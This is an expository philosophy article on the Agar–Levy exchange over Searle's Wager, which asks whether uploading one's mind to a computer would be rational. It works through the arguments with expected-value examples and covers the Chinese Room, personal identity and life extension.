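# The Agar–Levy exchange on whether mind uploading is rational

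## Searle's Wager as Agar first set it out

Mind uploading is the copying or transfer of a person's psychology from the brain to a computer. Nobody can do it yet, and discussions of it usually assume that the procedure would destroy the brain. Philosophers usually debate whether the person would still exist afterwards. Nicholas Agar, professor of ethics at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, asked instead whether uploading would be reasonable while that remains in doubt. He argued that it would not, and called his argument Searle's Wager, after the American philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program is never enough for thought. Neil Levy, a professor of philosophy at Macquarie University in Sydney who also holds a post at the University of Oxford, replied that the argument fails.

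Agar first set out the wager in *Humanity's End* (2010), a book against "radical enhancement" that takes on four of its advocates in turn. The wager appears in the part on the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Levy wrote an endorsement for the book but attacked this one argument in *Searle's Wager* (2011), published in *AI & Society*. Also in 2011, Agar went through the argument again in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where he thanks Levy. He replied to Levy's article in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), also in *AI & Society*.

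Jamie Bronstein, in a *Book review* (2010), described the book's general approach as precautionary, meaning that whoever proposes a radical enhancement has to show that the bad outcomes are avoidable. The wager is narrower because it concerns only prudential rationality (what it is reasonable for a person to do for their own good) and leaves aside what uploads might do to everyone else.

### What counts as uploading

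In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind. A laboratory could freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. Tiny devices could attach to neurons one at a time, model each neuron's behavior and replace it, until no neurons remain. Or a scanner with much higher resolution than any that exists today could copy the brain and leave it intact.

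Agar uses "uploading" for two things. The first is a single event in which a person presses a button and copies their whole psychology into a computer. The second is the decisive step in a gradual replacement of neurons by chips, after which the chips rather than the brain are the main vehicle of the person's psychology. He accepts that this step may have no exact date. Someone who swaps the neurons that process vision for something better has not uploaded on this definition. Agar expects people to want implants of that kind, but he objects to going as far as uploading.

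John Danaher, who followed the argument on his blog, reported both routes when he summarised the book in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011). A later summary of his, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted, limits the argument to copying and transfer. Agar's own wording is wider, which matters because on the narrow reading a person could avoid the wager by uploading slowly.

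Kurzweil is attracted to uploading because he thinks it would make us more intelligent. As Agar reports his view, signals travel at about 100 metres per second in the brain and about 300 million in electronics, so an electronic copy of a mind would think thousands to millions of times faster. The copy would also improve at the pace of technology, which Kurzweil believes is exponential, rather than at the pace of evolution, as brains do.

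### Whether a computer could have a mind

All of this is worth having only if someone is there to enjoy it, and to discuss that condition Agar uses two terms that Searle coined in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Weak AI, as Searle first defined it, is the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. Agar uses "weak AI" for a stronger claim. On his definition, its supporters hold that computers can only ever simulate thought, and that believing they really think is like expecting a computer model of a volcano to erupt.

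Searle's case against strong AI rests on a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of paper covered in squiggles. He looks the squiggles up in a very large rule book, written in English, copies out the squiggles it prescribes in response, and passes them back. The sheets passed in are questions in Chinese, and his replies are so good that a native speaker outside would assume the room understood the language. Yet he has only matched shapes to shapes, and understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that a faster computer with a longer program would be too.

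Searle's Chinese Room targets functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and makes the creature wince and try to get away. If that is all there is to pain, neurons have no special standing, and anything with the right organisation can be in pain. Other thought experiments with the same target had asked the reader to look at a strange system from outside. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the system, carrying out the steps.

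Searle concluded that whatever produces a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program cannot supply these. He counted brains as machines, so he accepted that machines can think. But an upload, as Kurzweil imagines it, is a person's psychology running as a program on electronic hardware, which Searle thought insufficient for a mind. The Chinese Room argument is strictly about understanding, but Agar extends its conclusion to consciousness in general. If Searle is right, Agar argues, uploading ends consciousness "just as surely as does a gunshot to the head". If Searle is wrong, uploading may be more like waking from an anaesthetic.

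Chalmers draws the same practical consequence from the dispute. No upload can be conscious if consciousness is essentially biological, but an accurate upload almost certainly is conscious if functionalists are right. He leans towards functionalism because nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he sees no difference in principle between them.

It would be hard to find out whether an upload would be conscious before deciding to upload. Agar imagines neuroscientists who remove the parts of a brain that do arithmetic, store them safely, and put in an implant. The patient then multiplies 5 by 5 and reports whether anything feels different. Even if nothing does, the patient could not tell whether the implant thinks or only computes and sends the results to the parts of the brain that are still conscious. Agar compares a longer series of such replacements to Alzheimer's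 disease without the lapses that alert the sufferer. Asking people who have already uploaded would not help much, since the machines would say they were conscious whether or not they were. Chalmers finds the scenario of gradual loss implausible, because it describes a person whose experience is draining away and who sincerely believes that nothing has changed, but Agar's argument requires only that it be possible.

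### The bet

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, proposed that people who doubt God's existence should treat belief as a bet. A believer gains an eternity in paradise if God exists and loses some time to religious observance if he doesn't. Since the prize is infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite loss, so the doubter should try to believe.

Agar borrows the form and does not endorse the original. A standard complaint against Pascal is that he left out possibilities, such as a God who punishes belief. Agar thinks his own bet escapes this, because a person either survives uploading or does not. He also assumes, for simplicity, that anyone who uploads consents to the destruction of the biological original. That leaves four outcomes:

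| | Strong AI is true | Strong AI is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | **A.** You live, with whatever enhancements a biological brain can take. You miss the larger ones. | **B.** You live, with the same enhancements. You have avoided death. |
| **Upload** | **C.** You live, with a longer life, a far greater intellect and no disease. | **D.** You are dead. A machine without consciousness has replaced you. |

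Agar's heading for the first column requires the upload both to be conscious and to be you. Chalmers separates these conditions. He observes that a perfect twin of mine would be as conscious as I am, but killing me would still be bad for me. So even if strong AI is true, the person who uploads could die and be replaced by a different conscious person. For someone deciding out of self-interest, that outcome belongs with D, so the chance of reaching C is somewhat lower than the chance that strong AI is true.

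A and B are the same life, so refusing to upload gives a known result whichever theory is correct, while uploading is a gamble between C and D. In the book, Agar wrote as if any nonzero chance of D were reason enough to reject the gamble, and Levy's 2011 objections centre on this claim. But Agar also defended two claims about how good and bad the outcomes are, and his argument depends more on these.

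### Why D is so much worse than B

Some people have very little to lose by dying. Agar's example is a patient about to die of cancer, who can choose between certain death from the disease and possible death from uploading. Danaher compares this to cryonics, the freezing of a body in the hope of a later cure, and says that a person with six months to live may feel there is nothing to lose.

Agar replies that the people who actually face the choice will probably not be in that position. He borrows the idea of longevity escape velocity (LEV) from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. LEV is the point at which new therapies add years of life faster than people use them up. Reaching it would take only steady enough progress against heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's, not a final cure. De Grey thinks that some people now alive may live for a thousand years. Agar claims only that LEV is likely to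 arrive before uploading, because uploading would require a complete science of the brain, the least understood part of the body, and exact knowledge of how to turn every relevant process into computation. If he is right, a candidate for uploading who refuses can look forward to centuries of healthy life, which D would take away.

Agar admits that he is guessing when he says LEV will arrive before uploading. If uploading came first, it could be rational for some of the terminally ill, though he thinks healthy people should still wait for LEV. Danaher returned to the point in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), puzzled that Agar rested so much on the order in which the technologies are likely to arrive. A dying person who is deciding whether to upload will either have access to the therapies or not, whatever was forecast decades earlier. That seems right. The LEV premise supports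 a prediction about what most candidates will stand to lose, but it cannot show that uploading would be irrational for all of them.

### Why C is not much better than A

Agar grants that the objective gap between C and A is very large, as Kurzweil's admirers will point out, but denies that the gap in value to the person choosing is nearly as large. He illustrates this with two lottery tickets, in a passage Danaher quotes from the book. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million, the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each has an expected return of $100,000, yet most people would not trade the first for the second. A million dollars pays for a Porsche, a cottage for one's parents and a trip to the pyramids. A hundred million adds a luxury apartment in Paris and a flight to the space station, which is better, but not a hundred times better. For someone who values the larger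 prize ten times as much as the smaller, the first ticket is worth ten times the second.

Agar argues that enhancement works the same way. People who keep their brains will already live much longer, free of disease, learn languages with ease and play better bridge. Uploading offers far more, but few of their desires are for what it adds. Desires move people to act, and people who want a mind the size of a galaxy can do little now to get one. Agar concedes that a billionaire would scorn the million, and that a superintelligence might likewise scorn the modest enhancements, but he answers that people must choose before they have that standpoint.

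He suspects that C may even be worse than A. Much of what people care about could depend on having roughly the minds they have. A parent would be appalled to learn that they will soon be unable to protect their children, and equally appalled to learn that they will soon not care to. (One heading in the 2011 paper swaps the letters A and C, but the table and the text under the heading make the comparison clear.)

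Danaher had two worries about the lottery. He suspected that it brings in risk aversion, which ordinary expected-value reasoning leaves out. But if the payoffs measure value to the person rather than dollars, the preference for the first ticket follows from expected value alone. His second worry, which is harder to dismiss, was whether Agar is predicting how people will react to the offer or telling them how they should. Agar moves between the two. He sets out to show that uploading is irrational, but much of what he offers is a conjecture about what candidates will prefer.

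### The break-even probability

Danaher wrote the wager out in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. He noted that there were no figures to put in. Even without them, the comparison reduces to a single threshold. Let death be worth 0, refusing *b* and successful uploading *a*, and let *p* be the chance of surviving the procedure as oneself. Then:

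- expected value of uploading = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pa*
- expected value of refusing = *b*

Uploading has the higher expected value only if *pa* > *b*, or *p* > *b*/*a*. The value of 0 assigned to death is a baseline, with *a* and *b* measuring how much better than death the other two outcomes are, so it does not imply that death is harmless.

Suppose that a successful upload is worth 150 (*a*) and a long biological life 100 (*b*). The break-even probability is 100/150, or about 67 percent. A person who gives themselves an 80 percent chance of surviving should upload, since 0.8 × 150 is 120. If Agar persuades them that the extra powers would satisfy few of their desires, so that *a* falls to 110, the threshold rises to about 91 percent and they should refuse, even though their opinion of Searle hasn't changed. The LEV premise affects *b*. For a patient with weeks to live, *b* might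 be 5, and with *a* at 150, a chance of survival just over 3 percent would be enough to justify uploading.

Agar's two payoff claims do not always make refusal the better choice. Danaher found that they did for the values he tried, but he could not prove that they always would. If *a* is 110 and *b* is 100, a person who is 95 percent sure of surviving does better to upload, with an expected payoff of 104.5 against 100 for refusing. Refusal is better at every probability only if C is no better than A, which Agar suspects but does not establish. Otherwise the wager depends on how likely Searle is to be right. Agar's 2012 reply addresses that question by appealing to epistemic modesty, which means giving real weight to informed and disinterested people who disagree.

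## Levy's objections of 2011

Levy argues that Searle's Wager fails to show that uploading would be unreasonable. He takes no position on whether it would be reasonable, as Danaher explains in the summary that the IEET reposted. His main complaint is that Agar relies on a rule of choice that nobody could follow. He also thinks that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes, and that Agar judges its risks and benefits from different points in time.

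### A rule against every possible death

Levy objects to a passage in *Humanity's End*. In it, Agar writes that where people can rationally disagree, nobody should treat the probability that Searle is right as zero, and adds, "This is all that the Wager requires." Taken literally, this means that any chance of death, however small, makes uploading irrational.

Agar gave Levy good grounds for reading him that way. In his 2011 paper, Agar repeats the sentence right after proposing that it is irrational to upload unless one is certain that Kurzweil is right. Later in the paper, he says that the payoffs are finite, so a tiny probability that Searle is right might not be enough to make uploading irrational. The two statements are inconsistent. Danaher had read the book before he came across Levy's article, and had never taken Agar to mean literally any risk. He thought Agar needed either a threshold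 above which a risk of death makes an action irrational, or the claim that uploading is much riskier than refusing.

The literal version would suit Pascal's wager, where the prize is infinite, but every value in Agar's bet is finite. If a successful upload is worth 150 and a long biological life 100, as in the earlier illustration, and the chance of death is one in a million, uploading has an expected value of 149.99985 and refusing has a value of 100. The literal rule would still require the person to refuse.

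In the second part of his summary for the IEET, Danaher sets out Levy's objection as a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. In outline:

1. Agar's argument requires only that people avoid any action with a non-zero probability of death.
2. That rule would forbid many other actions, including some that Agar thinks may be rational.
3. It would be absurd to forbid them all.
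4. So the rule is absurd.

Levy says in his abstract that the principle is "not action guiding", which is a worse fault than being too cautious. For example, the principle forbids crossing the road because doing so carries some risk of death. But staying at home also carries some risk of death, so the principle forbids every option and doesn't help a person choose.

Refusing to upload also carries a risk of death. Suppose the disease-free people Agar imagines each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident every year. Over a thousand years, each would have about a 39 percent chance of dying in an accident. Someone who must avoid every risk of death is therefore permitted neither to upload nor to refuse. Declaring death infinitely bad would bring back Pascal's arithmetic but would not help, because both choices would then carry an infinite expected loss and could not be compared.

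Danaher points out that philosophers use arguments of this form elsewhere. Some argue that a person unsure whether abortion is wrong should avoid it, because the moral risk of having one is much greater than that of not having one. Levy's reductio does not rule out such arguments, or a wager in which the chance of death has to be large enough to outweigh the gains. But anyone who offers such a wager has to say something about how large the chance is and how much the gains are worth, and Levy thinks Agar should do this.

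### The implants Agar accepts

Levy draws some of his examples from enhancements that Agar seems to accept, such as genetic modification. Neural implants are a better test because their danger, like that of uploading, is partly philosophical. Even if a surgeon fitted an implant perfectly, the patient could suffer a loss that no examination would reveal.

Agar accepts visual implants because they replace what he calls a peripheral part of the mind and leave intact the thinking people consider essential to conscious experience. Danaher reports that this policy depends on the brain being modular, that is, made of components that each have their own job and can be swapped without disturbing the rest. If that is right, a visual implant could be completely unconscious without doing great harm. It would pass on its results, like the arithmetic implant in Agar's thought experiment.

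Levy replies that the modular hypothesis might be false. For example, consciousness might depend on activity spread across much of the brain, in which case no part could safely be treated as peripheral. Replacing one part could end the patient's consciousness altogether. There is some chance of this, so under the literal rule Agar must also reject the implants.

Agar could still accept the implants by arguing, plausibly, that a single implant is much less likely to kill than a complete upload. But this argument compares probabilities, which the literal rule was supposed to make unnecessary. It also requires some idea of where the periphery ends, and by Agar's own account the patient could not find this out by having the operation and reporting how it felt.

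Philosophers still disagree about replacing a brain piece by piece. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) considers the reverse process, in which neurons gradually replace silicon parts, and uses it to question optimism about gradual replacement. Levy needs only a non-zero risk in the implant case, and this unresolved dispute is enough to establish one.

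### How likely uploading is to be death

Levy also makes a more modest claim in his abstract, that uploading is probably less likely to cause death than Agar recognises. This objection would still apply even if Agar dropped the literal rule.

Part of that chance depends on whether Searle or the functionalists are right. Agar concedes that Searle's side is less popular. He suspects that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to the Chinese Room argument, and he describes the idea that computation can fully capture the workings of the brain as their "dominant ideology".

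Even if Searle is right, uploading might not be death. Levy observes that Agar also relies on disputed claims about what it is for a person to cease to exist and about how bad death is, any of which might be false. Anyone who gives weight to a small chance that Searle is right should give the same weight to a small chance that one of these other claims is wrong, and those chances favour uploading.

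Levy objects most strongly to the step from lost consciousness to death. According to the organism view of personal identity, a person is a living animal and exists as long as the animal does, so someone in a permanent coma has lost consciousness but still exists. Danaher reports in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* that Levy suggests a "modified" organism view would block Agar's inference, so a person whose upload lacked consciousness might not have died.

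On the ordinary organism view, destroying the brain and body kills the person whether or not the computer is conscious, which makes uploading more dangerous than Agar says. Danaher shares Agar's puzzlement about how the view could help. The modification would have to be large, because it would have to let an organism survive after nothing biological is left of it. That is a little easier to imagine if the parts are replaced one at a time than if a machine scans the brain and then destroys it.

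Even if Levy could make the view work, it would be of little help to someone deciding whether to upload. Suppose they put the chance that the upload would be unconscious at 30 percent, and are 80 percent sure that a person who permanently loses consciousness no longer exists. Their chance of dying this way is then 24 percent rather than 30, but their chance of never having another experience is still 30 percent. Danaher notes that this outcome might be bad enough to avoid whether or not it is called death.

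Doubting that death is bad does not help much either. Epicurus held that death is nothing to the person who dies, since they are no longer there to suffer it. A reader persuaded by him would have less reason to fear a failed upload, but also less reason to want a longer life, which is one of the main things uploading offers.

The upload might also be conscious but be somebody else, a possibility that Chalmers separated from the question of consciousness. This adds to the risk, and Levy's doubts about Searle do not reduce it. So Levy has a reasonable case that Agar overstates the chance of dying in one particular way, but this does not show that the total chance of dying by uploading is small.

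### Whose standpoint counts

Agar describes the risk from the standpoint of the future people who will face the wager. He expects them to have reached longevity escape velocity, so they would lose far more from a failed upload than we would.

Levy objects that Agar changes standpoint when he turns to the benefits. Agar's claim that a successful upload would add little of value rests on what people want now. But the people making the choice will already have had the modest enhancements, perhaps for a very long time, and may want something more.

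The combination matters because the break-even probability is the value of refusing divided by the value of a successful upload. Suppose that someone today values the rest of an ordinary life at 30, a very long and healthy life at 100, and the extra powers of an upload at only 10 more. Someone in the future already has the long and healthy life, and values the extra powers at 100. These figures are invented, but they show what happens when the standpoints mix:

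| Standpoint | Refusing | Successful upload | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's throughout | 30 | 110 | 27% |
| The future person's throughout | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Risk from the future, benefit from today | 100 | 110 | 91% |

Uploading looks much worse in the last row than in either of the others, although nobody occupies that standpoint.

Agar's point that people must choose before they become superintelligent is only a partial defence, because Levy's chooser already has a long life and an enhanced biological brain when choosing. Agar says little about what such a person would want. His evidence that people lack the relevant desires is that they can do little about them beyond rereading Kurzweil's book and joining the World Transhumanist Association, but this applies to his readers rather than their distant descendants.

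Levy uses money to illustrate how a person's starting point affects their choices. In his example, someone can choose between a certain £1 million and a 1 percent chance of £150 million. The gamble has the higher expected return, £1.5 million, but most people would take the certain million because it would transform their lives. A multimillionaire might hardly notice another million, and might prefer the chance of a sum that would make a difference.

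How rich would they have to be? Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them. With *w* as starting wealth in millions of pounds, the two offers are equally good when:

ln(*w* + 1) = 0.01 × ln(*w* + 150) + 0.99 × ln(*w*)

The break-even point is a starting wealth of about £130 million. Below that, the person should take the certain £1 million, and above it, the gamble. The gamble is worth about as much as a certain £51,000 to someone with £1 million, and about £1.4 million to someone with £1 billion. So Levy is right that starting wealth can reverse the preference, though on this assumption a multimillionaire with £5 million should still take the certain £1 million.

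The gamble differs from uploading because a rich gambler who loses keeps their existing wealth, while a person whose upload fails loses everything they had. The bet would be more like Agar's if the loser also forfeited all their existing wealth. Logarithmic value would make that loss infinitely bad, so the figures here assume someone who cares only about the expected number of pounds. If they start with £1 million, they need about a 1.3 percent chance of winning before the gamble beats the guaranteed million. The required chance rises to about 47 percent if they start with £130 million, and about 87 percent with £1 billion.

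If Levy's money example included a risk of losing what one already has, wealth would make people more cautious. The same could be true of people who already have centuries of good health ahead. They might care more than we do about the powers that only uploading brings, but they would also be risking more to get them. Levy has shown that Agar cannot settle the matter by consulting present-day desires, but Levy's money example does not show that the enhanced would find uploading more attractive than we do, because it leaves out the loss that worries Agar most.

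### Investing in uploading now

Levy argues that if nobody can upload yet, the choice people face is whether to invest in developing the technology. He sees no reason to think this investment is irrational, especially if the eventual gains could be very large. Agar, by contrast, thinks that if uploading will be a bad bet, people should encourage AI researchers to work on other things and avoid the more dangerous paths.

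Levy's example is a man in his early fifties who takes up bridge. He has no interest in the game at present, but he expects to have time on his hands when he retires, and hopes that by then he will enjoy it. There is nothing foolish about that. People often prepare for interests they don't yet have, and in the same way someone might support research into uploading without now wanting to live as an upload. (Agar's answer is that the retired man will still be leading a recognisably human life.)

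Levy's argument gains some strength because a person can fund research into uploading and still refuse the procedure, just as the man can learn bridge and never play. The investment risks money rather than a life, so it can be reasonable even if uploading turns out not to be. It must still compare well with other uses of the money, including research into the life-extending therapies that Agar prefers.

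The bridge player can also visit a club and ask retired people whether they enjoy the game, and he has good reason to believe their answers. The investor in uploading cannot rely on such answers if Agar is right, because uploads would say they were enjoying themselves whether or not they felt anything.

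## Agar's reply of 2012

In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading*, his six-page reply to Levy, Agar gives up the rule that any chance of death makes uploading irrational, a change Danaher describes in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*. Agar now agrees that the probabilities matter, because the gains and losses of uploading are finite. A risk of death makes uploading irrational only if it exceeds some threshold of reasonableness, and Agar tries to show that the risk from uploading does.

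Agar had made the same point in his paper of November 2011, which appeared eight months after Levy's article went online. He wrote there that Pascal could ignore the quality of the arguments for God, but that a defender of Searle's Wager has to care how good Searle's argument is. This point takes away part of the wager's appeal, because the wager had seemed to let people decide about uploading without first deciding how plausible it is that computers could think.

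### How much weight to give Searle

Agar relies on a principle of epistemic modesty, which Danaher sets out, rather than on a figure, such as 5 percent, above which a risk of death becomes unreasonable. Under this principle, if other people disagree with you about a matter of fact, seem to have equally good access to it, and do not seem to have motives unconnected with it, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Searle meets these conditions, since he knows the same facts and arguments as his critics and still rejects strong AI. In the 2011 paper, Agar contrasts such opponents with those whose conclusions nobody has to take seriously, such as Holocaust deniers and tobacco companies that praise the health benefits of cigarettes. He adds that even Kurzweil accepts that science cannot entirely settle questions about consciousness.

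The 2011 paper also explains why philosophers tend to sound surer than they should. They reach a view by weighing reasons on both sides, then present it as a valid argument, which hides how close the weighing was. Calculators and phones compute without thinking, and Searle expects the same of future computers, while Kurzweil expects extra power and better programs to enable them to think. Agar thinks neither view is absurd, so even someone who argues for strong AI "with gusto" should accept that there is a real chance Searle is right.

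This argument is persuasive against anyone who gives Searle no chance of being right, but it does not establish how much chance to give him. Modesty also applies to Searle's supporters, who are in the minority by Agar's own estimate, so a reader who defers to informed opinion might settle on a low figure. In *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds*, Agar (2019) suggests that a credence (degree of belief) of 0.001 that a tree suffers when someone cuts it down is small enough to ignore, but that a credence of 0.3 that a machine with the full range of intelligent human behavior has feelings is not. Many people's doubts about uploading could fall in the wide gap between these figures.

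Agar's second reason for taking the risk seriously is that strong AI is tied to other disputed doctrines. His example is physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Strong AI could be true even if physicalism were false, but it would be less likely. Agar is a committed physicalist but admits he could be wrong, and he thinks this doubt should lower confidence in strong AI. If someone is 90 percent sure of physicalism, and thinks strong AI is 85 percent likely if physicalism is true and 30 percent likely if it is false, their overall confidence in strong AI should be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 79.5 percent.

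Danaher accepts the reasoning but warns that a long enough chain of uncertain claims makes almost anything look improbable. Five independent claims, each 90 percent likely, have only a 59 percent chance of all being true. The adjustment should also be made only once, so someone who had already considered physicalism when they put strong AI at 80 percent has no reason to lower the figure again.

Agar then imagines an omniscient being who offers people bets on their core philosophical commitments, such as physicalism, consequentialism or scientific realism. Someone who takes a bet wins a small sum of money if the commitment is true and dies if it is false. Agar is pretty sure that physicalism is true but would not bet his life on it, and he thinks other controversial doctrines call for similar caution.

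Danaher objects that this only restates Searle's Wager in a more general form. Agar needed a new reason to think the chance of death is large enough, and the bet does not supply one. This objection seems mostly right. The bet may expose some false certainty, because a person with no doubt about physicalism would take the free money. But refusing it reveals little about how much doubt a person has, because the prize is so small. By the break-even formula, a person whose winnings would make life 1 percent better should refuse unless they are more than 99 percent sure. If the prize made life ten times better, being more than 10 percent sure would be enough.

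### Why testing would be difficult

According to Danaher, Agar also argues that nobody can confirm strong AI by ordinary experiment. At best, people could confirm it for themselves by uploading, but they would have to take the risk first. Even this test could not show that strong AI is false, since nobody would be there to notice a failure.

The 2011 paper considers safer tests, including the arithmetic implant. Agar considers a patient who multiplies 5 by 5 slowly, adding one 5 at a time, and is aware of reaching 10, then 15, then 20. This case seems more informative, but an unconscious implant could send each subtotal in turn to the conscious part of the brain.

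Another test is to ask people who have already uploaded. Kurzweil expects uploads to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious, but Searle would predict the same behavior. Agar adds that the uploads need not be lying. If a sceptic challenged an upload, it would run the machine equivalent of looking inward and then insist that it was conscious.

Agar raises a further worry that has little to do with Searle, since even someone sure that some computers are conscious could share it. The brain does many things quickly and unconsciously, such as working out the path of a tennis ball or keeping the body upright, while conscious thought is slow. There might be a speed above which consciousness is impossible, in which case an upload that thinks a million times faster than a brain would not be conscious. Slowing the circuits down would remove the danger,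 but it would also remove much of the reason for uploading.

Agar doubts that people will be clever enough to settle the matter by the time they can upload, because they would have to decide before gaining the much greater intelligence that uploading is meant to bring. He points out that philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, despite having far better tools for studying the brain, whereas physicists regard ancient Greek physics as only of historical interest.

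All this shows that a conclusive test is unlikely. But Agar has conceded that the probabilities matter, so evidence can affect the decision without being conclusive. In the 2011 paper, he gives uploads' ability to convince people no more weight than a subprime lender's ability to convince home buyers that they can afford the mortgage. By 2019, he thinks that building a machine capable of all intelligent human behavior should make any reasonable judge more confident that machines can think. If so, uploads that convince people would somewhat weaken the wager, even though they could not refute Searle.

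### Whether a 20 percent chance is enough

Agar does offer one figure in the 2011 paper. He imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that Kurzweil is right. This person could defend strong AI vigorously in a debate, but would still allow a 20 percent chance that Searle is right. Agar contends that a credence of "twenty percent (or lower)" in Searle's view is enough to make uploading irrational.

He does not give a calculation, but the break-even formula provides one. If the chance of death is *q*, uploading has the lower expected value only when a successful upload is worth less than 1/(1 − *q*) times as much as refusing:

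| Chance that uploading is death | Refusing is better only if a successful upload is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times refusing |
| 5% | 1.05 times refusing |
| 20% | 1.25 times refusing |
| 50% | 2 times refusing |
| 90% | 10 times refusing |

A 20 percent chance of death is enough reason to refuse uploading only for someone who thinks a successful upload would be less than 25 percent better than a long, healthy, enhanced biological life. Someone who thinks it would be ten times as good should upload unless the chance of death is above 90 percent. Someone who thinks it would be no better has a reason to refuse at any real risk of death.

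Including the chance that the upload is conscious but is somebody else changes the result only modestly. If that chance is 10 percent given that Searle is wrong, the person's chance of surviving falls from 80 to 72 percent, and the multiple rises from 1.25 to about 1.39.

The payoffs therefore matter more to Agar's case than his defence of Searle does. Agar cannot support his view of the payoffs by appealing to epistemic modesty, because that principle covers disagreements about facts, and the value of a successful upload depends largely on what the person cares about. If it also covered values, it would count against Agar, since Kurzweil and his admirers have thought about uploading at length and want it very much.

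### What a successful upload would be worth

Agar argues that uploading would be a bad bet even for the enhanced future person whose standpoint Levy asked him to consider. Danaher finds that this part largely repeats the book, with more detail about what Kurzweil is offering. Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to take over lifeless matter and use it for thinking until "the entire universe will become saturated with our intelligence".

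Agar thinks this is less attractive than it sounds. Such a mind might be a kind of hive mind in which people lose much of their individuality, and its values might be alien to ours. People care about being individuals, and he expects they still will after enhancing their biological brains. The 2011 paper extends its concern about parents who stop caring for their children to moral and political ideals. An upload might be able to promote these ideals but no longer want to.

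Agar can answer Levy's point about starting wealth. Levy's multimillionaire wants more of something they already have, whereas an enhanced person who uploads might have to give up things they value, even if the procedure goes perfectly. But Agar is guessing about what people will value after centuries of enhanced life.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, says more about whose values should count. He sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but thinks his own values would make it a mistake for him to become either. Danaher had suggested that a gradual change might be less threatening. Agar replies that people have reason to resist dementia even when it comes on slowly.

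He also compares enhancement with growing up. Adults stop an eight-year-old from getting married because the child's adult self would probably object. Agar says the adult self has this authority because most children want to grow up. But an adult who does not expect to undergo radical enhancement can ignore a hypothetical posthuman who would think their marriage, or their love of Jane Austen's novels, worthless.

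The comparison helps people who already intend to stay human. But Agar accepts that for adults who expect radical enhancement, the enhanced self's judgement determines whether their present choices are good. Kurzweil looks forward to uploading much as a child looks forward to being an adult. So on Agar's account, it is hard to see why Kurzweil should judge a successful upload by his present human values.

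Danaher worries instead that uploading need not involve anything like Kurzweil's expansion, since a person might upload and remain recognisably human. He then asks how this would differ from an enhanced biological life of indefinite length. If there is no difference, Agar's argument succeeds, because uploading would carry a risk of death, however small, and bring no benefit.

One possible difference is protection from accidents. Someone with a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year can expect to live about 2,000 years. An upload with backup copies might last much longer without becoming any cleverer or stranger. If every year of life is worth the same, an expected 2,500 years would make up for a 20 percent risk of death, so even a modest upload could be worth more than Agar's argument allows. This assumes that restoring a backup brings back the same person, which is as controversial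 as uploading itself.

Agar also answers Levy's comparison with the man who learns bridge for his retirement. The man already wants an enjoyable old age with plenty of company, and can see how bridge might contribute to it. People can't see in the same way how being an upload would serve what they want now, and they might not even survive as individuals. Danaher thinks this reply has some merit. It weakens the analogy but doesn't show that funding the research would be irrational.

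### People who are about to die

In the reply, Agar keeps his exception for terminally ill people who cannot get life-extending therapies. He also accepts the general principle in his 2014 letter, where he writes that it makes sense to jump from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff, even though the jump could be fatal. He would still prefer to survive as a moderately enhanced human if possible.

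Agar also says his argument requires only that longevity escape velocity (LEV) is "likely to arrive sooner than uploading", the claim that puzzled Danaher. If this is a forecast from the present, then, as Danaher objects, it is irrelevant to a dying patient who has no access to life-extending therapies.

Alternatively, Agar may be advising a future patient to take a treatment that prolongs life for a while and hope that better therapies arrive before it stops working. Danaher thinks this advice would make more sense, but he does not find it in Agar's text. It would also not always be good advice, because a few more months of biological life might be worth less than a chance of successful uploading.

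The advice requires a lot of optimism about the therapies. Suppose that reaching LEV is worth 100 to the patient, that dying after a few extra months is worth 2, and that a successful upload is worth only 110, as Agar might hope. If uploading carries a 20 percent chance of death, its expected value is 88. Waiting is better only if the patient has more than about an 88 percent chance of living to see LEV.

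Danaher asks whether he has missed another interpretation, and the 2011 paper suggests one. In it, Agar says that people who can upload but do not expect to reach LEV face a different choice from the one we face now. He then says that recommendations about AI research should give more weight to the likelier order of events, in which LEV comes first. On this reading, the forecast is meant to guide what researchers work on today. That is a sensible use for it, but a future patient with no other treatment could accept the forecast, see that events had turned out differently, and reasonably choose to upload.

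## The argument since 2012

Levy does not appear to have published an answer to Agar's reply. Agar restated his case two years later in "On the Prudential Irrationality of Mind Uploading", one of twenty-one essays on uploading and machine minds collected in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick 2014).

The chapter follows the 2011 paper closely, keeping the wager, the two claims about payoffs and a section against copying oneself under nearly the same headings. One heading still has the letters A and C swapped. The opening is now about whether uploading is philosophically possible and how to respond to sceptics about conscious computers. Epistemic modesty and the tests for consciousness no longer have sections of their own.

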